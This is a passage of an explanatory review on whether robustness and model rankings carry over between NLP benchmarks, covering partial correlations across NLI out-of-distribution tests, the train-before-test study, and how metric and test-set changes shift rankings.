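A model that does well on one OOD test may just be a better model overall. Boglioni and colleagues tried to remove this effect and see whether robustness carries over from one test to another. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three of OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion) on either MNLI or SNLI. For OOD tests, they used whichever of the two the model wasn't fine-tuned on, plus WNLI, SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS. All of these are sentence-pair tasks.

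They measured accuracy at many points during training and then took three steps:

1. For each OOD test, fit a smooth curve that predicts the OOD score from the ID score.
2. At each point in training, subtract the predicted score from the actual one. If the curve predicts 55% on HANS and the model gets 60%, the remainder is +5.
3. Correlate the remainders from one OOD test with those from another.

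The result is a partial correlation. Each remainder resembles effective robustness, but the trend comes from one model during training rather than from many finished models. A positive correlation means that when the model does better than the trend predicts on one test, it tends to do so on the other.

The researchers found no consistent pattern in the partial correlations between tests. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. Larger models didn't have stronger correlations, and training on MNLI rather than SNLI made little difference. A gain on HANS during training is therefore poor evidence of a gain on PAWS, even for the same model.

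Some of the sign changes are probably noise. Several models stayed near 50% on some tests, the level of guessing, so their remainders there would be mostly random. Each model trained on at most 128 examples, and scores varied a lot between the three runs. For instance, after training on MNLI, the largest OLMo2 model averaged 81.8% on SNLI, with a spread of 24.8 points. OPT's OOD accuracy also rose and fell unpredictably during training, while OLMo2's was steadier.

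Unlike partial correlations within one model, the published accuracies show, at least roughly, whether two tests rank different models alike. For the seven models trained on SNLI, the average Kendall's tau between two OOD tests is only 0.23, ranging from 0.95 for HANS and ANLI to −0.43 for SciTail and WNLI. Most of the disagreement is about which of the two model families ranks higher, because the OPT models do better on SciTail and most of the OLMo2 models do better on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS.

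### Tuning every model before the test

Benchmarks may also rank models differently because some models have already been trained on relevant data, as with GSM8K and MathQA. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) controlled for this by giving every model the same training for each benchmark. They used 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They first tested each model without further training, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each benchmark's training data and tested that copy on the same benchmark. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

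| | Without tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tau between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Same, with insignificant differences as ties | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Mean tau between NQ-Open and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so a rise in tau from 0.52 to 0.76 means that the number of model pairs ordered differently on two benchmarks fell from about 440 to about 220. Without tuning, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties raises tau only from 0.52 to 0.58, so sampling error explains little of the original disagreement.

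Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to fine-tuning all the models on the same examples, which reduces the advantage of models whose earlier training data more closely resembled the benchmark.

Learning the form of the answer probably contributes too, as it did for OLMo-1B. NQ-Open is one of only two benchmarks in the study where models write their answers, and the experiment can't separate learning to keep answers short from learning the task.

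There is some evidence that the new rankings reflect more than answer form. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted ordinary text, a task that requires no special answer format. The text was from 2025, too recent for any of the models to have trained on. The mean tau between the rankings on this measure before fine-tuning and the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning was 0.78 for models without instruction tuning, but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models.

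The mean tau of 0.76 may somewhat overstate how well the rankings agree, because models of such different sizes are easy to rank. The researchers also left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve on them with fine-tuning, and a version of PAWS because its ranking without tuning was the reverse of nearly all the others. They attributed the PAWS result to an unusual prompt. These choices are defensible, but they removed some of the tests whose rankings were most likely to differ from the rest.

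The results also don't show which model is best without tuning, since a model can rank low before tuning and high after it. A team that will fine-tune a model on its own data should give more weight to the ranking after tuning, while a team that will use a model unchanged needs the ranking before tuning, on a benchmark close to its own task, though that ranking may not carry over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both. For many commercial models, only the ranking before tuning is available, because outsiders can't easily fine-tune them.

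Train-before-test also doesn't measure OOD accuracy in the usual sense, because it tests each copy of a model in-distribution, on the same benchmark the copy was trained on. A high tau means that the best model to fine-tune for one task is often among the best to fine-tune for another, not that a model fine-tuned on the first task will do well on the second without further training.

### Which effect is larger?

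The cleanest comparison comes from the SQuAD replication, because nearly the same models answered all the test sets and have scores on both metrics. These values of Spearman's rho, calculated from the published ranks, leave out XLNet:

| What changes | Rho |
|---|---|
| F1 to EM, newspaper questions | 0.995 |
| F1 to EM, Reddit questions | 0.995 |
| SQuAD to new Wikipedia questions, by F1 | 0.994 |
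| SQuAD to newspaper questions, by F1 | 0.987 |
| SQuAD to Reddit questions, by F1 | 0.981 |

The third row roughly measures how much the ranking changes by chance, since the new Wikipedia questions come from the same source as SQuAD's. Changing the metric changes the ranking about as much, and changing the text source changes it more. However, which effect looks larger depends on one submission, XLNet. When it is included, changing the metric on the newspaper questions changes the ranking more (rho = 0.970) than switching from SQuAD to those questions does (rho = 0.981).

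Other studies changed only the metric or only the test, and they used very different sets of models. Their values of Kendall's tau give some idea of the possible range:

| What changes | Models | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| F1 to EM, newspaper questions | 103 SQuAD systems | 0.95 |
| EM to human marking, NQ-Open | 10 fine-tuned systems | 0.66 |
| EM to human marking, NQ-Open | The same 10 and two versions of InstructGPT | 0.23 |
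| EM to a model judge, Quoref | 8 prompted models | 0.50 |
| Accuracy to worst-group accuracy, CivilComments | 6 ways to train BERT | −0.33 |
| One benchmark to another, no tuning | 61 models | 0.52 (mean) |
| One benchmark to another, after tuning | 61 models | 0.76 (mean) |
| One sentence-pair test to another | 7 models trained on SNLI | 0.23 (mean) |

This table does not rank the causes, because tau also depends on how widely the models differ in ability. It is higher when they differ widely, as the 61 models do, and lower when they are close, as the six versions of BERT are. The values for six to eight models are also very uncertain. Changing the benchmark can change the metric as well, since NQ-Open requires written answers and most of the other benchmarks are multiple-choice.

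Sampling error can't explain the largest effect of changing the metric on NQ-Open. InstructGPT with examples in its prompt gains 22 points relative to EMDR² when people judge the answers instead of EM. A rough unpaired calculation gives that change a standard error of 3.7 points, so it is about six standard errors from zero.

There is no comparable figure for seeds. McCoy and colleagues varied only the training run, while most comparisons of metrics used one finished version of each model. To compare all three effects, researchers could fine-tune each model with several seeds, test every version on several OOD sets and score the same answers with each metric.
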